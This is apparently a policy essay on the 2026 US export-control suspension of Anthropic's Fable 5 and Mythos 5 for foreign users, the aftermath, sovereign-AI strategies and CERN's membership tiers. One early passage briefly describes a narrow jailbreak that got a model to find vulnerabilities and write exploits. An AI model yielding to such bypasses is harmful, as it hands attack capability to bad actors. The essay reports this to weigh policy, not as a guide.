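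A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government also has a legal argument. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless points out that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses.

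Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence could get everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model despite the order.

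Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of revenue at stake. The tests also measure only what the Amazon researchers obtained. An official might reasonably have worried about what a better version of the trick would produce, especially since Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, and similar narrow bypasses exist for every developer's models. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one such bypass would set a standard that would halt nearly all new releases.

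On the public evidence, I think Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. The government's general worry is easier to defend than its remedy. An American criminal could have typed the same prompts as a foreign one, so a ban by nationality makes sense only if the main danger was foreign intelligence. Even then, it's hard to see why the ban had to include allied governments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable", according to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*.

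Anthropic was also already in court with the US government over the Pentagon's decision in March to label the company a supply-chain risk. Foreign customers could not tell how much of the cut-off was about safety and how much was about this domestic dispute, though the dispute doesn't prove that the order was a punishment.

### How one letter reached every user

Foreign customers could use Fable 5 only through an API, and its weights never left the United States, so giving them access doesn't look much like exporting a product. The government apparently relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if that person is in California. Reddie explains that it is unsettled whether existing law supports treating access to a model this way.

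The Commerce Department had earlier taken the opposite position on a related service, telling cloud companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Anthropic might have had a decent case in court, but it had to comply before it had time to make one.

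Foreign governments had no formal part in this. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

The order told Anthropic to exclude only foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off Americans because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account may show a billing address but not citizenship, and many people reach a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could break the rules if its foreign employees used a sales platform or coding tool that passed their requests to a controlled model.

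This crudeness may have helped foreign users, because American companies lost Fable 5 too and had a reason to press for its return. If developers learn to verify nationality quickly, a future order could spare Americans, and foreigners would lose that support. Better identity checks would make each order less disruptive overall but leave an outer-tier state's access less secure.

### Getting the models back

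The government first made exceptions for listed organisations. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Reddie quotes the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 before an Indian bank could.

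On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful to customers abroad than before the shutdown.

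Accounts conflict on whether access to Mythos 5 remained restricted. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to restore access for its other American and foreign partners. The next day it added a note stating simply that access to both models "is now restored". At the end of July, however, the Atlantic Council described Lutnick's letter as confining Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Winter-Levy and colleagues wrote in October that the government had removed its restrictions.

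Most likely, the formal export controls ended on 30 June, but the terms for lifting them still limited who could have Mythos 5. The note of 1 July would then mean that the model was running again, not that every former partner had it. Some foreign access had resumed by September, when the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5. Neither Anthropic's posts nor the press accounts give a date for restoring access to the earlier foreign partners.

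| User | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| US organisation on the government's list | Back after 19 days | Approved after 14 days |
| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | Back after 19 days | Approved after 14 days |
| Foreign Glasswing partner | Back after 19 days | Still waiting after 18 days; date of return not public |
| Foreign customer outside Glasswing | Back after 19 days | Had no access before the order |

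Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work, but the US government still ended up with more access to Anthropic's models than it had before. The published commitments include nothing for foreign governments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

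### GPT-5.6 and the "trusted partners"

On the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners could use the model at first, and OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. Reuters describes this as a request, whereas Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the government barred the release. The difference may not have mattered much to OpenAI, because the government had issued an order against its competitor two weeks earlier. The government later dropped this restriction too.

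A delayed launch attracts less protest than a shutdown because nobody loses a service they already rely on, but it could still leave foreign users months behind. A treaty that only prohibited the core from withdrawing models would not cover delays, so outer-tier states would also need a deadline for receiving each new model.

America's allies tried to negotiate a way around the June order. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models. These discussions were mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomatic source told Rose and colleagues that the partners could be countries or companies. A partner country's government might decide which hospitals and banks used the model, whereas if the partners were companies, Washington could approve a French bank and refuse the French government.

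The summit was not expected to produce a statement on the plan. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter called the American organisations on his list "trusted partners". The talks may have helped bring about the wider release on 30 June, but there is no public evidence of this. Most countries that might join an outer tier were not at the dinner and would have had even less influence.

### Access rules up to December

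Access to the newest models remained conditional, as Britain found in September. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it also required organisations to pass its own Cyber Verification Program to use the model. The program has several tiers, which allow different security uses.

Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had been accepted. The announcement shows that an Indian company could get the model, but not how freely it could use it, because Data Ingenious did not disclose its tier. On 1 December, unwire.hk reported that Mythos 5.2 had become available on a cloud service for the US government, where approved customers can use it for work covered by American arms-export rules.

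The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced broader controls on chips on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect four days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world if the centres provide large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

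Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with some exceptions. For all of these countries except the United Arab Emirates, one exception covers certain American companies and their subsidiaries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. If Brazil, for example, lost access to an American model and fell back on an open-weight one, it would need chips to run it, and the easiest chips to obtain might therefore be in a data centre that an American company controlled.

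The same rule repealed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had introduced the control, but the bureau had not been enforcing it. The repeal doesn't necessarily make frontier models easier to share, because the June order restricted access to two models whose weights stayed in the country. It's unclear whether the repeal would make another such order harder to issue.

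### What users abroad lost

Nobody appears to have measured the effects of the cut-off outside the United States. The claims of harm come from critics at the time. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* argued that the order damaged software security worldwide by taking tools from defenders, many of whom are not American. More than 100 security experts made a similar case in an open letter. Their reasoning is plausible, but neither group measured successful attacks, late repairs, or customers' financial losses.

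Some Glasswing participants reported a total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, or about 1,060 a day. This is the only large figure available, and it isn't detailed enough to determine whether discoveries fell sharply in late June. Weekly figures for partners in each country might show such a fall, but Anthropic has published only the total, without the severity of the flaws or the share that have been fixed. The partners also did their own counting.

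Most users of Fable 5 probably lost little, since the public had had it for only three days. A company could usually return to Opus 4.8, though Greenberg Traurig notes that switching models might require new checks on data handling and promises to customers. Software that automatically used Anthropic's latest model could have failed without warning.

This makes the June cut-off a poor test of deep dependence. A health ministry that had relied on a model for five years might have no older model that could do the same work, so nineteen days without it could be much worse than losing a new product in its first week. But the order did show that a supplier's government could end access in one evening, for friendly countries as well as hostile ones, over something that none of the foreign customers had done. That risk exists however long customers have used the model.

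### What a treaty might have changed

One case is too little evidence for a useful estimate of the risk of a cut-off. OpenAI opened its first commercial API to a large language model in 2020, so June's order is the only known government cut-off of this kind in about six years. If such orders arrived at random at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 0.004 to 0.93 orders a year, which is wide enough to support almost any view of whether access is worth the risk. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because governments will have more reason to restrict models as the models become more dangerous.

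The foreign users in June had contracts with a company, and the company had to obey its government. In a joint project, the US government could itself promise to maintain access. If it cut them off anyway, other members could accuse it of breaking a treaty and might suspend their own commitments in response. This would put them in a stronger position than if they could only ask the commerce secretary for an exemption.

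It is more doubtful that the promise would hold in an emergency. Many trade treaties contain exceptions for essential security interests, and the United States would probably insist on one here. Arbitration also takes months, whereas the June order took effect within hours and lasted less than three weeks. A treaty might therefore do more to shorten a long cut-off than to prevent a sudden one.

The Atlantic Council proposes rules for American law that a treaty could borrow. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model and send Congress a written finding within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. In a treaty, the finding could go to every member. The time limit would have made it harder for Washington to use an indefinite shutdown as leverage in negotiations, though it would not have ended June's order any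 sooner.

Guarded weights inside the user's country would have protected users more immediately. Under the arrangement described earlier, in which the supplier renews a 12-month approval every month, a 19-day dispute would not have interrupted anyone's service. But the core could not then quickly switch off a model that really was dangerous, which outer-tier states might want it to do as much as anyone.

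A partial answer would be to let the core suspend a model in an emergency only if it also suspended the model for its own citizens. This happened by accident with Fable 5 because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, and the model came back for everyone on the same day. For Mythos 5, the government could separate users by organisation, and it let Americans back in first. An equal-suspension rule would give the core a reason to keep emergencies short, but it might be hard to enforce if the core's military kept using the model in secret.

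A government-run project would also lack one of the checks present in June. Anthropic was a separate company with its own interests, and it publicly disputed the government's evidence within hours. If the government that could order a cut-off also ran the project, the project's staff might not be free to dispute its evidence. But the government would already know the model and its safeguards well, and might be less likely to panic over a report from Amazon.

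## How governments without frontier models have responded

After the cut-off of June 2026, governments outside the United States and China could no longer treat access to frontier models as an ordinary purchase. Their responses are some evidence of whether access to outputs is enough for them, because a government content with access would have little reason to spend heavily on its own model.

What a government spends is better evidence of what it wants than what its ministers say. A minister who calls foreign models a threat to sovereignty may be bargaining for better terms or repeating what a domestic AI company wants. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, warned in June that Europe risked becoming technologically insignificant without sovereignty. He may be right, but his company sells AI to customers who want that sovereignty. Spending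 can mislead too, since a government may fund an AI company mainly to create jobs. A poll asking officials or voters to choose between guaranteed access and an expensive model of their own would help, but nobody appears to have published one.

Governments have tried four responses: negotiating better access, controlling supplies that AI developers need, using open-weight models, and building models themselves. Many combine several of these.

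### Negotiating better access

ORF Middle East reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister in Singapore, told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume the country would always get frontier models early.

The EU has asked for access to frontier models while planning to depend less on that access. At the G7 summit in June, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, days after one of those efforts had cut off European customers. The praise may have been sincere, but it could also have been a way to seek an exemption. Meanwhile, the Commission had proposed laws to reduce Europe's reliance on American technology companies.

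Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes one of the fullest cases for access deals in *Import Imperatives*. He argues that other countries have too little money, energy, chips and talent to catch up, and that even their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He thinks a mediocre national model could be worse than none, because ministers might wait years for it to improve while pushing hospitals and businesses to use it. He recommends long-term agreements between governments and several developers, designed around three risks.

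| Risk | What the supplier does | Leicht's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Being gouged | Raises prices or stops offering its best model | Software that can switch between suppliers |
| Being pinched | Diverts scarce computing power to its own training or domestic customers | Servers run by several companies in several countries, with some at home |
| Being cut off | Ends access altogether | Secure domestic servers for national security, and a weaker model kept going by close allies |

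The first two remedies depend on suppliers behaving differently from one another, so they would do little against an order that applied to every American developer. Leicht accepts that a country can completely avoid the third risk only by building everything itself, which he thinks would bankrupt it.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) also urges these countries to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That advice assumes they will have access to frontier AI.

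A country can offer data centres in return for access. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. He suggested a country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could ask a developer for the same access that the developer's American customers get. Forethought adds that countries could buy shares in the developers, or use so much AI that a cut-off would cost the developers a lot of revenue. Heavy use is a risky way to gain leverage, because a cut-off would hurt the customer too.

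The United Arab Emirates has tied itself more closely than most countries to the United States, and Chatham House uses it as an example of alignment with one AI superpower. Alignment lets a country get advanced technology without paying the full cost of inventing it, but leaves it exposed if the superpower's priorities change. The American chip rule of November 2026 still required licences for the Emirates and denied it an exception given to Brazil and Indonesia. Washington may have been worried about chips reaching China, but the case suggests that investing in American AI doesn't ensure dependable treatment.

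### Supplying what the developers need

Japan and South Korea have more to bargain with because they are important to the chip supply chain. Both belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to reduce what it called "coercive dependencies" in technology supply chains.

According to VOA (2026), the United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to work together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy systems and computer networks that AI supply chains need. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

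The declaration, as VOA describes it, protects supplies on their way to AI developers but doesn't promise the partners any access to the resulting models. Membership could still help them, because the United States might hesitate to cut off a country whose factories it relies on. But it could also weaken their bargaining position, because a country that has promised to coordinate against supply disruptions would find it harder to threaten one. Singapore signed the declaration and was still subject to the November chip rule.

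Several of these governments rely on the United States for defence and might have signed almost any reasonable text, so the signatures don't show that the governments are satisfied with output access.

Countries can also look for leverage further from the chip industry. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht pointed out that if AI designs new medicines, someone still has to test them and build the plants that make them. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are strong in this kind of advanced manufacturing. Leicht thinks the United States would have a reason to rebuild its own industry, which would reduce this leverage.

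### How far behind the free models are

A country can use open-weight models without negotiating with anyone. Leicht lists foreign open models as one of the three main ways countries import AI today, along with API access and consumer subscriptions. Companies often adopt these models without any government policy, but governments have used them too. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

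Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag with an index that combines many tests, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153.

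In late 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag at three months and about 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly since then. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in each model's score.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for. It concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. However, testers often run open models through outside companies, and a badly configured service could make the models look worse than they are. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for checking furniture assembly from photographs.

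Open models have become more useful even though the gap hasn't closed. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

The lag matters so much because it determines what a state loses in a cut-off. Suppose that the length of task a frontier model can complete doubles every *D* months. A fallback that is *L* months behind can then complete tasks

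2<sup>−*L*/*D*</sup>

times as long as the frontier model can.

| Lag of the fallback | Frontier doubles every 7 months | Frontier doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 50% |
| 8 months | 45% | 25% |

The same lag does more harm as progress speeds up. In the earlier example of an outsider's choice, a good fallback raised the acceptable yearly chance of a cut-off from 32% to 53%. A state with a poor fallback should accept a far lower risk of being cut off.

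How much a government needs frontier access also depends on what it uses AI for. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* distinguishes uses that need frontier models from those for which "good enough" AI will do. An older model would probably be adequate for a clinic translating leaflets, but might not be for a cyber defence agency facing attackers who have the latest one.

Open models also give governments less independence than they appear to. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. Leicht asks whether Chinese companies will keep publishing strong models once other countries depend on them. If they stopped, a state that had already downloaded the weights would keep them, so the risk is that it would gradually fall behind rather than suddenly lose access.

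### The case for building jointly

Abecassis and colleagues published their blueprint for jointly building a frontier model in November 2025, before most of these events. They use the term "bridge powers" for the candidate countries, which have significant talent, data and computing power but are too small to sustain a frontier programme alone. In their view, such a country can either import foreign AI and become dependent, or limit its use and become weak. They compare four strategies.

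| Strategy | Near the frontier? | Sovereignty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, with a delay of several months | Supplier can deny service | Low at first |
| Adopt open models | Behind, and perhaps falling further behind | Some dependence remains | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind | Partial | High for each country |
| Build in partnership | Achievable, by pooling resources | Strengthened | Shared |

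The fourth row describes a plan and the other three describe existing practice, so the comparison favours the partnership. As one reason for optimism, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But this total includes people who left their home countries long ago and might not return.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle. The memo estimates that the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025 and the rest of the G7 had 79,000, about 7% as many. Abecassis and colleagues respond that the partnership need not match American spending in the short term, since DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with less money.

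Their cost projections for 2028 reach $6.6 billion for a single training run and $20.6 billion for a single computing cluster. These projections assume that training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold. According to one forecast cited in the memo, the leading clusters of 2028 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The partnership might also have its own outer tier. The blueprint allows different levels of participation, from founding members to "research partners", and lets the founders decide who may license or hold the models. Poorer countries could end up depending on Canada and Europe instead of the United States. Abecassis and colleagues think a group of states with different interests would find it harder to withhold a model than a single state would, which is plausible but untested.

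### Leicht's much higher price

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) considers what would follow if access deals failed. He argues from two main premises, that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that no ally can rely on the American government to share it. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model and must compete at full scale, using methods already known to work. Leicht calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

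He still considers imports the best route to a good outcome. He also invites sceptical readers to treat the essay as proof that the project would never work.

In the interview with Reed, Leicht put the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, and he expects it to rise by about $100 billion with every six months of delay. A project starting in December 2026 would therefore cost around $600 billion. He calls these figures educated guesses. For comparison, at the growth rate in the bridge-power memo, buying the leading cluster in each year from 2027 to 2030 would cost

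10.8 + 20.6 + 39.1 + 74.3 ≈ $145 billion.

The difference comes partly from the scale of each plan. Leicht wants about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Five European gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would provide a sixth of that.

The richer democracies could afford a joint project costing $500 billion. Spread over four years, that is about 0.4% of the combined yearly output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. But Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree to pay its share for a product with no clear buyers. The project would also need American chips, and probably American coding models to help write its software. The US government could refuse to supply either, or retaliate in an unrelated area, such as intelligence sharing on Ukraine.

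He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because of their ties to the United States. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia have since signed the San Francisco Declaration. Signing it doesn't prevent a country from joining a rival project, but the signatures fit his worry that Washington could win over the members one at a time.

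The blueprint and *The Moonshot* disagree most about the value of partial success. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would still bring researchers home, create useful data and build public services. If Leicht's premises are right, it would leave its members poorer and nearly as vulnerable as before. A model a few months behind the frontier would be a valuable fallback in a dispute like June's, but it might not deter a country with far stronger military AI.

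### The money so far

Canada and Germany have committed some money to joint work. Their Sovereign Technology Alliance of February 2026 began as a declaration of intent, and CityNews' *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* (2026) mentions no sum. By autumn they had promised to fund LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Canada will give up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). The money will pay for staff, computing equipment and a German office.

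LawZero wants to develop a safer kind of AI that predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its combined grant is less than a tenth of the projected cost of one leading training run in 2027, so LawZero's backers can hardly expect its AI to replace American models soon.

Canada made a larger commitment on 29 October, announcing that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion, in stages, in Cohere, which is merging with the German company Aleph Alpha. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada would not wait for others to decide the future of AI. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that in return Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs and keep its headquarters in Canada. These terms are common in industrial policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is meant to secure independence rather than jobs.

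Canada's investment in Cohere is part of a C$7 billion funding round that also includes Nvidia. At Cohere's announced value of C$35.7 billion, Canada would own about 4.5% of the company. Its influence over Cohere would come mainly from Canadian law and the conditions of the deal, not from its shares.

C$1.6 billion is about 1% of what Leicht's project would cost each year. In November 2025, France and Germany also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to attract public and private funding and the support of 30 leading researchers, according to ECFR's *Capability club*. No group of governments has publicly committed anything close to the cost of a frontier model.

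Governments may be spending only these modest sums because they think access plus a decent fallback is good enough. Or they may want much more but be unable to persuade their treasuries, or fear American retaliation. The richer governments' steady spending on domestic companies suggests that access alone doesn't satisfy them.

### Choosing without knowing the future

Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that the right response depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how large the frontier premium is, neither of which anyone can predict. These two unknowns produce four possible scenarios.

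In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of computing power bring fast, dramatic gains, and the gap between the best models and cheap ones is large. Developers learn to block distillation, and the United States can keep the best systems to itself. Allies might lobby for access for their government agencies, but public access to the most powerful models would be tightly restricted. The other worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Going by the names, Tiered Access has a similarly large gap but slower progress, while the other two have cheap models close behind the best.

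When open models are only slightly behind the frontier, governments have more reason to use them and adopt AI quickly, because a cut-off would do little harm. Dependence becomes dangerous if the gap is large, and fast progress leaves less time to build an alternative. Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap suggests that Chokepoint World hasn't arrived. But Epoch can't compare open models with ones that developers haven't yet shown anyone, and the gap between those may matter more as restrictions spread.

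Winter-Levy and colleagues think control over an essential supply is useful in almost all of these futures, and most useful in the most dangerous ones, but difficult to acquire in time. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s, which took decades to produce its current position. A country without such an industry would do better to keep several options open, such as by training engineers who could run an open model or help build a joint one.

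### What lower-income states have been offered

Most lower-income countries couldn't afford a share of a frontier model, so their spending is weak evidence of whether they want one. In their diplomacy, they focus on access and skills. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in its global series to be held in the Global South, and the organisers emphasised spreading the benefits of AI across regions, according to ECFR.

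Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements. They scored how strongly each one emphasises several principles and combined the scores as

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN's new AI dialogue and scientific panel scored 0, and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, scored +2. The UN process, the African Union's AI strategy and the BRICS statement all received the highest mark for the goal of closing the gap between rich and poor countries, while none of the eight Western-led arrangements did. The scores depend on the researchers' reading of official texts, so they may reflect diplomatic language more than priorities.

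WAICO, which China proposed in 2025, also scored +2. It is open to any sovereign state and requires no commitment to democracy or human rights. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

The next day, Chinese president Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Shared equally among 130 countries, that would be about 38 places each. Trainees would keep their skills if a supplier withdrew its models, but 38 people could not staff a national AI programme.

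These governments may be asking for access because they think they can get it, and they may want more. At the WAICO launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). That suggests some influence over decisions, which neither a training course nor an API provides.

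WAICO seems unlikely to give its members much influence. Guey and colleagues, writing a month before the signing, found that its design didn't yet settle who would pay or who would make decisions. Xinhua's accounts of the signed agreement describe broad aims but don't mention joint model training or any say for members over what Chinese developers build. Those developers already publish weights that any country can download, so WAICO will need to offer its members more than access.

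## CERN's associate members and non-member contributors

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets many states take part without a vote. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually borrow its shared funding and central laboratory, but CERN has also long worked with governments that accept less than full membership.

### Who pays, who votes and who gets the jobs

CERN has 25 member states and 11 associate members, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. The members run the laboratory through its Council. The Council approves the research programme and the budget, appoints the director-general and admits new states (CERN slides, 2017).

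Each member has one vote, whatever it pays. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* lists Germany's share of the members' total for 2026 as 20.4% and Estonia's as 0.17%. Contributions matter more in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. To recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed support from a majority of the states voting, and those supporters had to provide at least 51% of all members' contributions. No member comes close to the 52% of votes that the United States would hold in "Intelsat for AGI".

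CERN introduced its present form of associate membership in 2010, mainly to establish formal ties with states already taking part in its research, according to CERN Bulletin's *Broader horizons ahead*. *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) explains that the rules differ for states on their way to full membership. *News from CERN International Relations* (Tsesmelis, 2019) also gives the rules for observers, states that have made a large contribution to one of CERN's major projects. Another 43 states, including China and Iran, have cooperation agreements.

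| Grade | Contribution | Council | Staff posts | Industrial contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Full share, based on national income | Seat and vote | All posts | Firms can bid, with no cap |
| Associate on the way to membership | At least 25% of a full share, then rising | Can speak but not vote | Fixed-term, with rare exceptions | Firms can bid, up to a cap |
| Regular associate | At least 10% of a full share | Can speak but not vote | Fixed-term only | Firms can bid, up to a cap |
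| Observer | Large contribution to a project, such as CHF 25 million for the next upgrade | Can speak but not vote, mainly on that project | No right from this status | No right from this status |
| State with a cooperation agreement | Agreed project by project | No seat | No right from the agreement | No right from the agreement |

Both kinds of associate pay at least 1 million Swiss francs a year, a minimum that has risen with costs since 2019.

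The Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus' *Νόμος που κυρώνει τη Συμφωνία μεταξύ της Κυπριακής Δημοκρατίας* (2026) contains the full terms of one associate's agreement. Cyprus can't attend the Council's closed meetings. It can speak in the Finance Committee, and if it gives an opinion on a matter that goes to a formal vote there, CERN must pass that opinion on to the Council.

The jobs and contracts that Cyprus wins should not normally be worth more than its contribution. If they approach that level, CERN can stop Cypriots from applying for posts and Cypriot firms from bidding until the total falls. The agreement doesn't guarantee that Cyprus will reach the cap, so the country could pay every year and win very little.

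Cyprus has some protection against expulsion. The Council can end its status only if Cyprus no longer meets the criteria or seriously breaks its obligations, and either side can take a dispute to an international tribunal.

### Joining an experiment instead

Many physicists care more about a place in an experiment than about the Council. CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), collides particles inside four main detectors. A separate collaboration of universities and laboratories runs each detector. CERN builds the accelerator but pays only part of the detectors' cost.

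The institutes and their funding agencies provide most of the rest. They sign memoranda of understanding with CERN that specify the money and equipment each will supply, according to CERN's guide to participation. A university can join even if its government has no seat on the Council.

An institute might make several hundred sensors, ship them to Geneva and help install them. Its physicists can then analyse the data, which the collaborations also copy to computing centres in many countries. After a period of technical work for the experiment, the physicists become authors on its papers. They can also lead a collaboration. When CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, Joe Incandela of the University of California headed one of the two collaborations responsible, although the United States had no vote in the CERN Council.

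CERN limits lower-tier governments' votes and their share of jobs and contracts, but their scientists still help design and build the instruments. Most designs for a joint AGI project would keep outer-tier states out of the building work as well as limiting their votes. If lower-tier states are content at CERN, that is evidence that states can do without a vote, but much weaker evidence that they can do without development rights.

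### The United States, India and Pakistan

The United States has never been a member of CERN, but in 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million to the LHC and its detectors. At the end of 2024, American institutes had 2,101 of CERN's roughly 12,400 users (CERN, 2025), which was more than any member state had.

The United States had few good alternatives, because Congress had cancelled a larger American collider in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. But its contribution gives it influence outside the formal voting rules, because CERN relies on it for essential parts. American laboratories are supplying magnets and other equipment for the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade designed to produce many more collisions. CERN reports that delays to some of the American equipment have also held up assembly work in Canada.

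Members have not been entirely happy with this arrangement. In 2019 the Council approved a plan to press non-members with many users to pay a fair share of the laboratory's running costs, as Tsesmelis describes.

The table compares India and Pakistan, which chose to become associates, with two members and two non-members. The last column is each country's share of the staff divided by its share of the budget, so 1 means the two shares are equal. The staffing figures come from *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN* (Evrard, 2025), a set of slides presenting the views of CERN's Staff Association.

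| Country | Status | Contribution for 2026, in Swiss francs | Users, end of 2024 | Staff return, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Member | 251.9 million | 1,260 | 0.30 |
| France | Member | 159.7 million | 856 | 2.72 |
| India | Associate | 18.9 million | 158 | 0.32 |
| Pakistan | Associate | 2.0 million | 35 | 1.16 |
| United States | Observer | No annual membership payment | 2,101 | – |
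| China | Cooperation agreement | No annual membership payment | 472 | – |

India has won only about a third of the staff posts its payments would suggest, though this return has risen from 0.09 in 2020. Pakistan's return rose from 0.48 to 1.16 over the same period. Neither figure includes industrial contracts, which could raise the overall return. If India's cap works like Cyprus's, the combined value of its posts and contracts should not normally exceed 18.9 million francs this year.

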